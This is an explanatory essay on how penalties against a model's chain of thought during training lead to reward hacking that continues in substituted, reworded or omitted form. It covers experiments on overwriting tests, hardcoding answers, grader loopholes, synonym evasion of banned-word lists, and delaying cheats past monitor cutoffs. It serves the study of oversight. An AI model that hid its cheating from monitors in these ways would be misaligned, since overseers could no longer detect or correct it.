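# Penalties on a Model's Reasoning and the Shift to Permitted Substitutes

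## How a penalty can move a plan instead of ending it

A large language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Many current models write at length before they give an answer or take the action the user asked for. They split the problem into steps, try an approach, correct errors and start over. This text is the model's chain of thought. It interests people who oversee such models because it sometimes contains a plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from the reasoning of misbehaving models.

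When a developer finds a line in a model's reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat, the obvious remedy is to penalize such lines during training. Sometimes the model then stops cheating. Other times it switches to a method the penalty doesn't cover, or keeps using the same method but rephrases or omits the line that revealed it.

### From a flag to a penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Several of the experiments below use a version called GRPO, which Cundy and Gleave (2025) describe briefly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the procedure makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those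 that score below it less likely. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model this way on 16 prompts at a time, with 16 answers to each. The procedure doesn't take into account why an answer scored well, so a trick that earns a high score also becomes more likely.

The score usually depends only on the final answer. Training also changes the chain of thought, but only to the extent that this helps the model reach answers that score well. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain of thought may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

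A penalty on the reasoning ends that arrangement. A monitor (a simple program, another language model or a person) reads the reasoning and flags forbidden content, and each flag lowers the reward. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...*, write the resulting reward as the task reward minus a penalty on the chain of thought. Developers can also monitor the model's output, as Wong and colleagues did with a model that wrote no reasoning. A gentler response to a flag is screening, which leaves the flagged attempt out of the training update.

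Someone also has to decide what counts as forbidden. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of legal norm by when their content is set. A lawmaker fixes the content of a rule before the conduct, for example as a list or a numerical threshold, while a judge settles the content of a standard, such as "reasonable", when applying it to the conduct. Lawyers have long disagreed about which works better. A monitor that searches for banned words enforces a rule. A language model that decides case by case whether a passage shows an intent to cheat applies something much closer to a standard.

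### Four responses to a penalty

In one of the training environments that Wong and colleagues built, the model receives a programming problem and earns 3.0 points if its code passes the tests, plus 0.5 if the code compiles. A function named run_tests() runs the tests, but the model can redefine it in its submission so that the tests check nothing. Doing so is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task the reward is meant to measure.

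Suppose a coding agent in this position does write out its reasoning, including the line "this is hard, so I will overwrite run_tests", and a monitor penalizes that line. Training can then change the agent in any of four ways.

| Response | What the agent submits | What its reasoning contains |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment: the agent gives up the aim of passing without solving the problem | An honest attempt, which may fail | Work on the algorithm |
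| Plan substitution: the aim stays, and a different, unflagged plan serves it | Code that returns stored answers for the test inputs it has seen | A plan to "handle the known cases directly" |
| Rewording: the plan stays, in unflagged words | The redefined run_tests() | A plan to "set up a light checking harness" |
| Omission: the plan stays, and the reasoning no longer mentions it | The redefined run_tests() | Work on the algorithm |

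The flags stop in all four cases, so the developer cannot tell from a falling flag count which one has happened. Abandonment and omission can even produce identical reasoning. The difference is in the code, and to find it the developer needs to check the code with a method that was not part of the penalty.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a model simple programming problems and showed it two of the three tests for each. The model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, but the hidden test would expose this. A second model read the reasoning and lowered the reward when it saw signs of hacking. Hacking declined for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then increased again, with reasoning that the monitor no longer caught. If the run had been stopped at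 step 400, the model would have appeared to have abandoned hacking.

The same researchers ran a mathematics version in which the grader accepted any negative number as correct. The model wrote reasoning that read as a genuine solution, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. The reasoning omitted the plan to use the loophole, but the plan had not changed. Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about penalties. The researchers had primed the models to find the hacks, with training examples in the programming task and hints in the mathematics one. And in the mathematics task, the misleading reasoning appeared even when no monitor affected the reward, though the monitor made it worse. Omission after a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, unless researchers have also trained the model without the penalty.

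Rewording and omission both leave the plan unchanged, but the difference matters because the model may need the text to do the task. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning "load-bearing" when the model relies on its particular words to get its answer. Load-bearing reasoning can change its vocabulary and still work, but a model that omits it must either do the reasoning internally or perform worse. Korbak and colleagues argue that current models have to pass any sufficiently long series of steps through written text, because their architecture gives them no other working memory for it. So a penalty on an elaborate scheme should tend to produce rewording, while a penalty on a simple one can produce omission without hurting performance. For example, overwriting run_tests() takes only a line or two of code, so the agent hardly needs to think about it in writing.

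A penalty can also make a model abandon its plan. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that could edit its own tests, and monitored it with a classifier that reads the model's internal states while it writes code. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the agent kept producing honest, correct solutions. The monitor also learned to recognize failed attempts to cheat. An agent that deletes one test and then fails another earns no reward but is still trying to cheat, and a monitor that learns only from successful cheats would miss it. The penalty was never applied to a written chain of thought, so the result covers only the agent's actions.

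### The nearest unblocked strategy

The best-known argument for why a blocked plan gives way to a similar one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The nearest unblocked strategy is the permitted option most like the forbidden one.

Yudkowsky tells a story about programmers who build an AI to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and attach a large penalty to administering heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it turns to inventing an unscheduled one. They forbid it to administer psychoactive drugs by force, and it designs a separate machine to do so. When they extend the ban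 to machines, it proposes paying people to administer the drugs, and later running an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch, it goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. But once it is too capable for the programmers to edit, it discovers that it can alter brains to make their own opiates.

An option X ranks highest under some criterion, and the programmers subtract a penalty that they believe covers everything wrong with X. The new highest-ranking option is then likely to be X′, the closest option to X that the penalty doesn't cover, because most of what made X score well is also true of similar options. Each step in the story is a hypothetical plan substitution, and none requires the AI to resent its programmers or want to outwit them.

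Yudkowsky states three preconditions. The system must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that when one route is closed, it can find another that serves the goal equally well. The domain must be so rich that nobody can list all the options similar to the forbidden one. And the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value.

Tic-tac-toe has few enough options that a prohibition can hold. A designer who wants a program never to play the center can check each remaining square and confirm that none serves the same strategic purpose. Chess is far too large for that, but it fails to meet the last precondition. Its rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so designers can give the program the real goal instead of endlessly patching particular moves. Even so, Yudkowsky imagines a poor early chess program that, for some odd reason, keeps moving its queen to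 the right edge of the board. If its designers forbid that, the queen may well go to the left edge. He adds that people often do something similar when a law penalizes a profitable practice, though he considers people a poor analogy for algorithms.

The coding agent meets all three preconditions. Training rewards whatever raises the score. A programming language offers more ways to cheat on a test than anyone will list, and Jiang and colleagues name several ordinary ones: rewriting what a test asserts, storing the expected outputs, and treating the visible inputs as special cases. Passing the tests is also only a proxy for writing a correct program.

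Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the entry that he agreed with the reasoning but doubted its relevance. He thought a design that maximizes some quantity and rules out bad solutions with an improvised penalty was "totally doomed" for many other reasons, and he expected sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky answered that the alternatives Christiano had in mind, agents that act on human approval, would probably also end up searching a rich space for a maximum. Christiano's expectation about what people would build has not held up well. Researchers now routinely use a task reward minus a monitor's penalty, which is a design of the kind he dismissed, and some do so specifically to see how it fails.

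The argument about Yudkowsky's AI may not carry over directly to language models. That AI surveys its options and takes the best. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, so a substitute that the model never tries can't take hold. Which substitute is "nearest" therefore depends on what the model already writes occasionally, as well as on resemblance to the forbidden plan.

Cundy and Gleave's results give some support to this reading. They trained models with a detector that flags lies in the answer, under a reward that favored undetected lies. When they used GRPO, in which the model generates its own answers and gets scores for them, models trained with weaker detectors lied more than 85% of the time. When they used DPO, which learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs, the rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detection. Both methods used the same data. The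 experiment tested false answers and did not penalize reasoning, but it suggests that how much a model explores in training affects whether it finds lies the detector misses.

### When honest work wins

The argument so far lets us predict what the next-best cheat will look like, but not whether that cheat beats doing the job. A little arithmetic helps with the second question.

Let L be the size of the penalty. Let p be the detection rate, the share of cases in which the monitor flags the substitute, and let f be the share in which it wrongly flags honest work. The substitute earns a task reward Vs and honest work earns Vh. On average, then, the substitute nets Vs − pL and honest work nets Vh − fL. Honest work wins when

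Vh − fL > Vs − pL,

which rearranges to

L(p − f) > Vs − Vh.

The left side is the extra penalty that cheating attracts. The right side is the extra reward that it brings.

In an invented example, the penalty L is 1. The forbidden plan earns 1.0 and the monitor always catches it, so it nets 0. The substitute earns 0.95 and the monitor catches it 10% of the time, so it nets 0.85. Honest work earns 0.4 because the problems are hard and honest attempts often fail. The penalty removes the forbidden plan's advantage, but the agent still does more than twice as well by cheating as by working honestly. Honest work nets more than the substitute only if the monitor catches the substitute more than 55% of the time. If the monitor also wrongly flags honest work 20% of the time, honest work nets only 0.2 and that threshold rises to 75%.

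GRPO strengthens this effect because it compares each attempt with the average for its group. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at one problem. The forbidden plan nets 0, the monitor misses the substitute, which earns 0.95, and two honest attempts earn 0.4 each. The average is about 0.44. The substitute scores far above that, so training makes it much more likely. The honest attempts score slightly below the average, so training makes honest work a little less likely, even though the monitor flagged neither attempt.

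Raising the penalty L can make honest work the better choice only if the monitor flags the substitute more often than it flags honest work, because L multiplies the difference between those two rates, p and f. If the monitor flags the substitute 10% of the time and never flags honest work, any L above 5.5 is enough. If it also flags honest work 5% of the time, L must exceed 11. But at an L of 12, honest work nets −0.2 and the substitute nets −0.25, so an agent does better than either by submitting an empty file, which earns nothing and attracts no flags.

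Economists who study law enforcement derived a similar condition long ago. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, consider a person who weighs the gain from an offense against the expected fine, when courts sometimes acquit the guilty and convict the innocent. Both errors weaken deterrence, because wrongful acquittals lower the expected fine for offending and wrongful convictions reduce the benefit of obeying the law. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that in the standard theory the two errors weaken deterrence equally, which matches subtracting f from p above. Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking up useful activities at all, which corresponds to the coding agent's empty file.

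Experiments confirm that a penalty's size matters, up to a point. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a strict checker re-examined a few groups of answers at each training step. When the checker's verdict replaced the original reward, so that a cheat in those groups lost only its gain, the hacking rate late in training was 46%. When the same audits imposed a penalty, the rate fell to 0.04%. In another configuration, however, a much heavier penalty held hacking to about 2% early on, but the rate then climbed to 10% and, after a restart of the training software's optimizer, to 45%. These figures describe what the models submitted, not their reasoning.

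Wong and colleagues provide a real case of the full condition. They calculated expected rewards in their test-overwriting environment under a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, and got 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for passing, reproduces both numbers. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times in ten. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns 1.55 on average, and it loses 3.0 one time in ten. On these figures, honest work has the higher expected reward once the monitor's accuracy passes roughly 82%. The simulated monitor made its errors at random, so the model had no pattern to learn and p stayed at 0.9 throughout.

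The probability of detection, p, is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because real monitors do not err at random. Cundy and Gleave assigned 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. With those payoffs, honesty should be the better policy once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But the GRPO-trained models kept lying in response to the great majority of questions until the detector caught roughly 70 to 75% of lies. This is probably because the detection rate was an average over the lies in a fixed dataset, while the trained models settled on lies that the detector missed, for which the true p was close to zero. A developer who measures a monitor's detection rate before training and puts it into the formula will therefore get an answer that is too optimistic, perhaps by a wide margin.

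The formula also leaves out a factor that helps the developer. Training procedures often penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior, so a substitute far from what the model would normally write incurs a larger penalty. Cundy and Gleave found that with a detection rate near 70%, a strong penalty of this kind drove lying toward zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies.

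Finally, the agent is choosing among many substitutes, and honest work has to beat the best of them. An agent that swaps one cheat for another may lose a little task reward, the 0.05 in the example. An agent that keeps the original cheat and only rewords or omits its description keeps the full 1.0, provided that the monitor reads only the reasoning and the model can do without the missing text. For honest work to win, detection then has to exceed 60% instead of 55%. This margin is small, but it always favors changing the description, which may be part of the reason that experiments have found far more altered descriptions than altered plans. Another part, surely, is that altered descriptions are easier to look for.

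## A list of banned words applied to a model's reasoning

The simplest and most purely rule-based monitor is a program that searches a model's reasoning for strings on a list. Skaf and colleagues trained small models against monitors of this kind in 2025. They worried that customers or regulators might push developers to train visible signs of harmful intent out of a model's reasoning.

Each attempt earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it lost some reward for every listed string in the chain of thought:

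reward = task reward − c × (number of listed strings),

where c is the price of one string. The prompt didn't ask the model to disguise anything, so the only incentive to change its vocabulary came from the penalty.

### Multiplying without the usual terms

The multiplication runs used Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a version with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model had to multiply numbers too large for it to handle in one step, so it split each problem into smaller products in writing. Its reasoning was naturally full of ordinary multiplication terms.

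Skaf and colleagues first banned a single string. The model replaced it with an equivalent that wasn't banned and kept multiplying the same way. When they banned seven strings, the model found another equivalent. Their longest list had about seventy strings, which they got by asking ChatGPT for synonyms, and the model found one that ChatGPT had missed.

This is rewording because only the name of the operation changed. The aim was still a correct product, and the method was still to split the problem into parts.

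The reward formula favors substitutes because a correct solution that uses listed terms n times earns 1 − cn, while the same solution in unlisted terms earns 1. A model that leaves out the steps also avoids the penalty, but it gets more answers wrong. Making c larger doesn't help, because a string matcher never flags an unlisted term. Seventy entries didn't cover every way to write "times", and there are surely far more ways to cheat on a programming test.

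A developer could ban whole families of words instead of exact strings. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word-guessing game Taboo, tried this without any training. One of its methods blocks every piece of text that shares a stem with a forbidden word, so the model cannot produce the word or its inflected forms and has to use synonyms and paraphrase. The method also sometimes blocks a harmless word that shares a root with a forbidden one. A longer or looser list therefore raises the rate of false flags and still leaves the model free to use equivalents.

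### Overwriting the substituted text

The new terms might have played no part in the model's reasoning. If the model were working out its answers internally, a reader could learn little from the text about how it reached them, whatever words it used.

The researchers checked this on a simpler task, in which the model follows a series of coin flips and reports which side ends up showing. They had banned the usual names for the two sides, and the model had learned to use substitutes. *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL*, an online post about the same experiments, describes the test. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and measured its accuracy over 320 samples.

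| What the researchers wrote for the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| Only the label that opens the first line | 98% |
| The label and a fixed first entry (three versions) | 50%, 55% and 56% |

The second row shows that the interruption itself did no damage, so the loss came from the content of the entry. A model that kept track of the coin internally would have stayed near 98%, so this model depended on the substituted text.

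However, the test's score may not distinguish a model that trusts the forced entry completely from one that loses track of the problem and guesses. There are two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time, and a fixed entry is presumably also correct for about half of the problems. The researchers read some of the outputs and had the impression that the model continued as if the forced entry were true.

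Xin (2026, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*) ran a version that can tell the two apart. The models tracked four letters as they swapped places among four boxes, and wrote out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the final answer exactly matched what the wrong arrangement implied. With 24 possible arrangements, a guess would match only about 4% of the time. These models were under no penalty and used plain words.

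Xin tested 25 open models. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the false step 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% of the time at 14 billion. Some of that gap comes from differences in skill, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an error forward. But even when the smallest models had made no mistake of their own up to that point, their answers followed the false step only about 40% of the time.

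Without written steps, none of the models did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. On problems with two swaps, however, the success rate without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest fully trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. Omission therefore gets easier as models grow, but only on short computations. Xin also cites earlier work on more natural tasks, in which larger models often depended less on what they had written.

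### Names that were never on the list

In a third task, Skaf and colleagues penalized a 7-billion-parameter model for using some names, then tested it on others of the same kind. The model replaced those too, although training had never penalized them. It had learned to avoid the category, not just the names on the monitor's list.

This makes one simple safeguard less reliable. A developer might leave a few telltale words off the penalty list and count them separately, as a check that training hasn't touched. If avoidance spreads to similar words, that count will fall along with the flags, and the developer will take the drop as confirmation that the model's behavior has changed, even if it hasn't.

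### Runs that produced no substitute

The effect was harder to get than the multiplication results suggest. *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL* describes it as "difficult to achieve", and many of the paper's coin-flip runs failed. With the final settings, only one run in three produced a model that both answered correctly and avoided the banned strings. In some runs the reward stayed flat for long stretches even though changing a single letter would have raised it.

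The models rarely tried a substitute on their own, but when the researchers suggested one in the prompt, the model learned to use it quickly and consistently. Mixing ready-made evasive solutions into the training data also sped up learning, and adding more of them sped it up further. This supports the earlier point that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already tries. Multiplication has several ordinary names, so a model will sometimes write one of the less common ones, but there are hardly any ordinary alternatives to "heads" and "tails" for the two sides of a coin.

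The researchers adjusted the training to keep the model's outputs varied, and they introduced the ban in two stages. The second stage covered two single letters, which are common in ordinary prose. When that penalty started too early, the model could learn to shorten its reasoning to almost nothing, and its accuracy collapsed. The success rate of one in three therefore comes from training that the researchers had tuned to favor the effect. However, a commercial training run makes far more attempts, and a rare substitute only has to appear a few times to take hold.

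### Larger models

Quick trials of the coin-flip task gave much the same results with a 7-billion-parameter model as with the 3-billion one. Later studies have tested much larger models, but mostly to see whether a model can change its reasoning when told or trained to, which is a different question.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models with at least 30 billion parameters readily learn to reason in openly altered text, but mostly fail to reason inside text that looks like innocent work on something else. The paper puts the results of Skaf and colleagues in the easier category and notes that the reasoning there stays legible. A person reading the multiplication transcripts would see at once that the model was multiplying. A language model used as the monitor would probably see it too, though such monitors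 have their own weaknesses.

Asking a model to avoid certain words in its reasoning works poorly. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for the evaluation group METR, gave four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters instructions about their reasoning, some of which were to avoid particular words. On the main test, the models complied 2.9% of the time on average. After fine-tuning on 240 examples, they complied 8.8% of the time, and word avoidance was among the skills that improved most. Larger models generally complied more often. Among OpenAI's models, compliance rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 15.4% for GPT-5.2.

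Following an instruction to avoid certain words takes deliberate control over the reasoning. Training with a penalty can work without that control, because it requires only some variation in the model's wording and a reward that favors the unflagged variants. This is why a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty could avoid the listed words when models many times its size couldn't do so on request, even with synonyms allowed. Low compliance with instructions is therefore weak reassurance about what training against a word list would do to a large model.

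### When the model has something to hide

Skaf and colleagues asked their models to multiply correctly, which is a harmless task. The models had no bad aim to abandon, so a penalized model could only reword its steps, omit them or start getting answers wrong. The experiment shows how easily wording shifts under a penalty, but it can't show how often a model planning to cheat would give up the plan instead.

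Jiang and colleagues came closer to that case, though only for submitted code. Their prompt told the coding agent to make its tests pass by any means necessary, and one of the penalties they compared came from a classifier based on word statistics. Given one cheating and one honest solution, the classifier initially rated the cheat as more suspicious 96% of the time. After 240 training steps, it did so only 14% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. The agent had stopped writing comments in most of its cheats, and 339 of the 344 cheats the researchers examined got past the classifier. Cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions.

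A second penalty used 22 features of the files. Most described how the code was structured, and the rest matched particular inputs and outputs. This penalty held cheating to 1.2% over the same 240 steps. An agent can delete its comments and still cheat, but it can't rewrite a test without changing the structure of the test file. When the researchers used only the features that match inputs and outputs, cheating was 10.5% after 120 steps.

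In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The usual cheat was to hard-code the answer to the visible test. Their monitor cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer from there, instead of looking for particular words. It relies on the theory that a cheat needs no working, so the final answer will appear early.

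In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the median score at the end of training was zero, the least suspicious value possible. Yet 16%, 88% and 94% of attempts in the three runs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. In the two runs that mostly cheated, the models had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, so the cheat appeared only after the monitor's cutoffs. They still planned to hard-code the answer, as before, and only the hidden tests revealed which runs this was happening in.

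## A language model as judge of another model's reasoning

Unlike a string matcher, a language model used as a monitor can read for meaning, so changing a few words shouldn't be enough to evade it.

According to Anwar and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a language model monitoring another model's reasoning can lose much of its accuracy once its verdicts count toward that model's reward. Anwar and colleagues' own experiments, revised in October 2026, track this loss on three tasks and test a partial remedy. The model usually kept using the same cheat but stopped mentioning it. The results therefore mostly concern omission and are weak evidence about whether a penalty pushes a model toward a different plan.

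### Three tasks with loopholes

The Python task is the one described earlier, in which the model can hardcode the answers to two visible tests and a hidden third test reveals the hardcoding. It uses 974 short problems from a collection called MBPP, and code that passes both visible tests earns 1 point.

The mathematics task has about 62,000 problems, each of which a small model from Meta solved less than 10% of the time. The grader accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer, so the hack is to answer with any negative number. The hints in the prompt included a promise of higher rewards for negative answers.

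In the third task, the model translates a mathematical statement from English into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. It doesn't have to prove the statement. The model earns a point if the Lean compiler accepts the translation, but the compiler checks only whether the Lean is well formed, so a model can earn the point by dropping the mathematics and submitting a statement that amounts to "True". No simple test can determine whether a translation is faithful, so the researchers used another language model to measure this. They did not use its judgments in the reward in the main runs.

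The model in training was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with a coding variant for Lean. The monitor was a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. It read the problem and the reasoning, but never the final output, and returned one of two verdicts. On the mathematics task, it judged only whether the response genuinely solved the problem or exploited patterns or shortcuts. Its instructions didn't mention negative numbers. The Python monitor had three criteria, one of which counted the lack of a detailed general solution as hacking, and the Lean monitor had six.

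On the Python task, the monitor's approval added 1 point and a flag subtracted 1. A hack that the monitor approves earns 2 points, and a hack that it flags earns 0. The untrained model solves about 69% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt that the monitor approves earns about 1.7 on average. Honest work should earn more than hacking on average as long as the monitor catches more than about 15% of hacks, which seems easy for a language model.

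### Hacking with and without the monitor

The table below shows averages over the last 100 training steps. The final column gives the accuracy a monitor would have if it approved everything, which equals the share of attempts that weren't hacks.

| Task | Reward | Hacking rate | Correct solutions | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if it approved everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 4% |
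| Python | Task and monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99% | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

With no penalty, the Python model hacked nearly every problem and was often open about it. In one sample it wrote that it had only two cases to handle and could hardcode the results. With the penalty, hacking dropped early but the drop didn't last, and by the end the monitor did no better than if it had approved every attempt. In a sample from these runs, the model wrote that it would go through a tuple (a Python list of fixed length) and leave out any nested tuple. Its code instead compared the input with the two visible test inputs and returned a stored answer for each.

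This is good evidence that a penalty can cause omission, because the runs without the penalty serve as a control. The examples that primed the model to hack can't explain the difference, since they contained hacked code and no reasoning. But under its third criterion, the monitor could flag very brief reasoning even if the model admitted nothing, so the penalty may also have trained the model to describe a general solution at length. The penalized models did write the longest reasoning in the comparison.

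On the other two tasks, the model's reasoning stopped matching its output even without the monitor's penalty. Adding a minus sign takes no written steps, so the task reward does not encourage the model to keep mentioning it. With the penalty, the monitor's accuracy on the mathematics task fell from 32% to 6%. On one problem, the penalized model worked out the correct answer, 285714, and then submitted −285714. The correct answer would have earned the same task reward, so by this point the minus sign looks more like a habit than a way to avoid solving a hard problem.

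On Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell from 16% to 1%, but the accuracy of a monitor that approved everything would have fallen from 15% to 2%. The monitor was apparently missing nearly all the hacks before the penalty, so the drop mostly reflects the extra hacking.

Anwar and colleagues observe that hacking rose more slowly with the monitor than with the task reward alone. On Lean, however, the runs penalized by the monitor ended with more hacking than those without it, and faithful translations almost disappeared.

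The damage may also extend to other tasks. Other research from 2026 found that models which learn to hide cheating from a monitor also hide it on tasks they never saw in training.

### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

It is hard for a person to notice the problem by reading the transcripts, and two scores from Google DeepMind help to show why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage as whether the reasoning contains all the steps needed to reach the final output. A language model assigns both scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Random characters get 0 for legibility, and a complete proof gets 4 for coverage.

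Anwar and colleagues scored their trained models this way. Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case, so the reasoning was about as readable as the scale allows. Coverage varied much more:

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The first two rows show that fluent reasoning can leave out most of what produced the output. The Lean model wrote sensible sentences about the inequality it was supposed to translate, then submitted three statements that each amounted to "True". Someone who checked its reasoning only for gibberish or private codes would have found nothing wrong. The mutual-information reward in the last row is the remedy, discussed later in this section.

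A model can also score high on coverage while hacking almost every time, if the hack is one small step at the end. The penalized mathematics model scored 3.27 while hacking 97% of the time. A transcript that derives 285714 step by step lacks only the decision to change the sign. On two of the tasks, the penalty raised coverage even as it ruined the monitor's accuracy. Emmons and colleagues explain that coverage isn't meant to test whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. They designed the scores for correct answers to hard problems and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

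### Two kinds of monitor error

A monitor that sees only the reasoning has to predict, at least implicitly, what output the reasoning will lead to and judge whether that output would be a hack. Anwar and colleagues define an error for each task.

The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to understand what the reasoning implies. Formally, it measures how far the monitor's expectations about the output differ from what the model tends to produce after that reasoning. The monitor that read about leaving out nested tuples expected a general program, but someone who knew this model well would have expected stored answers, because by then those usually followed such descriptions.

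The *elicitation error* measures how far the monitor's verdict on a given output differs from the correct verdict. A monitor with this error might predict exactly what the model will submit and still misjudge it, by labeling a hack acceptable or honest work a hack.

If G is the information gap and E the elicitation error, the monitor's accuracy falls short of an ideal monitor's by at most

√(2(G + E)).

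Both quantities are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula gives an upper limit, so a monitor can do better than that limit. A monitor with neither error would match the ideal.

Better instructions can reduce the elicitation error. When the researchers tried a Llama model from Meta as the mathematics monitor, it flagged 53% of honest solutions as hacks. They rewrote its instructions to describe the negative-number loophole and to list ordinary techniques, such as factoring, that it shouldn't flag. The false-flag rate fell to 13%. When they trained with a penalty from this monitor, hacking stayed low in two of three runs. In the third, it spread to nearly all the problems and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. The researchers could describe the loophole only because they had built it themselves.

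Even an ideal monitor is limited by what the reasoning contains. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let I be the mutual information, given the prompt, between the reasoning and whether the output is a hack. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I) over reading the prompt alone. If the model writes the same clean reasoning whether it hacks or not, I is zero and the reasoning can't help any monitor.

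High accuracy also takes disproportionately more information. Suppose half of all attempts are hacks and nothing in the prompt shows which. The monitor then starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the reasoning must supply at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%. A model can therefore make a very accurate monitor mediocre by leaving out only part of the information its reasoning used to reveal.

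### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues' remedy is to reward the model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The calculation uses the groups of attempts that GRPO already generates for each prompt. For a given attempt, it takes the probability that the model assigns to its output after its own reasoning. It then compares this with the average probability of the same output after each of the reasonings in the group:

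Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log[(1/K) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x)].

Here x is the prompt, zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and output of attempt i, K is the number of attempts in the group, and π is the probability under the model. The sum runs over all K reasonings, including the attempt's own. The average of Î is a lower bound on the mutual information between reasoning and output.

In a hypothetical group of four attempts, one ends in hardcoded answers. If the reasoning in all four describes a general solution, the hardcoded output might have a probability of 0.5 after any of them. The two terms then cancel, and Î is zero. If the model instead writes in that one attempt that it will hardcode the answers, the output might have a probability of 0.8 after that reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is then 0.275, and Î is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. The maximum for four attempts is ln 4,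 about 1.39.

The reward is min(aÎ, b), where a scales the estimate Î and b caps the reward. In practice, the researchers also adjust the estimate for the length of the output. Nobody has to specify what counts as a hack, because informative reasoning is rewarded whether or not the output is honest.

That neutrality is why the new reward has to work together with the monitor. An open hack earns the new reward, but the monitor penalizes it. A hidden hack gets past the monitor but earns little of the new reward. Honest work with detailed reasoning can earn the new reward and avoid the penalty. On the Python task, a was 20 and b was 0.5. Based on the average estimates from the trained models, a hidden hack would earn about 2.1 points in total even if the monitor never caught one, and a typical honest attempt would earn about 2.2. This small margin grows as the model gets better at the problems.

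The results with all three rewards were much better than with the monitor alone:

| Task | Hacking rate | Correct solutions | Monitor accuracy | Correct solutions when trained on the true measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12% | 71% | 89% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 1% | 19% | 94% | 24% |
| Lean | 26% | 23% | 51% | 34% |

The final column comes from models whose reward had no loophole, for example because the Python code also had to pass the hidden test. Even those models had a hacking rate of 7% on Python and Lean, because an honest program also counts as a hack if it has a bug that only the third test catches. So on Python, the remedy removed nearly all the hacking that training could be expected to remove. This looks like abandonment, based on the output as well as the reasoning.

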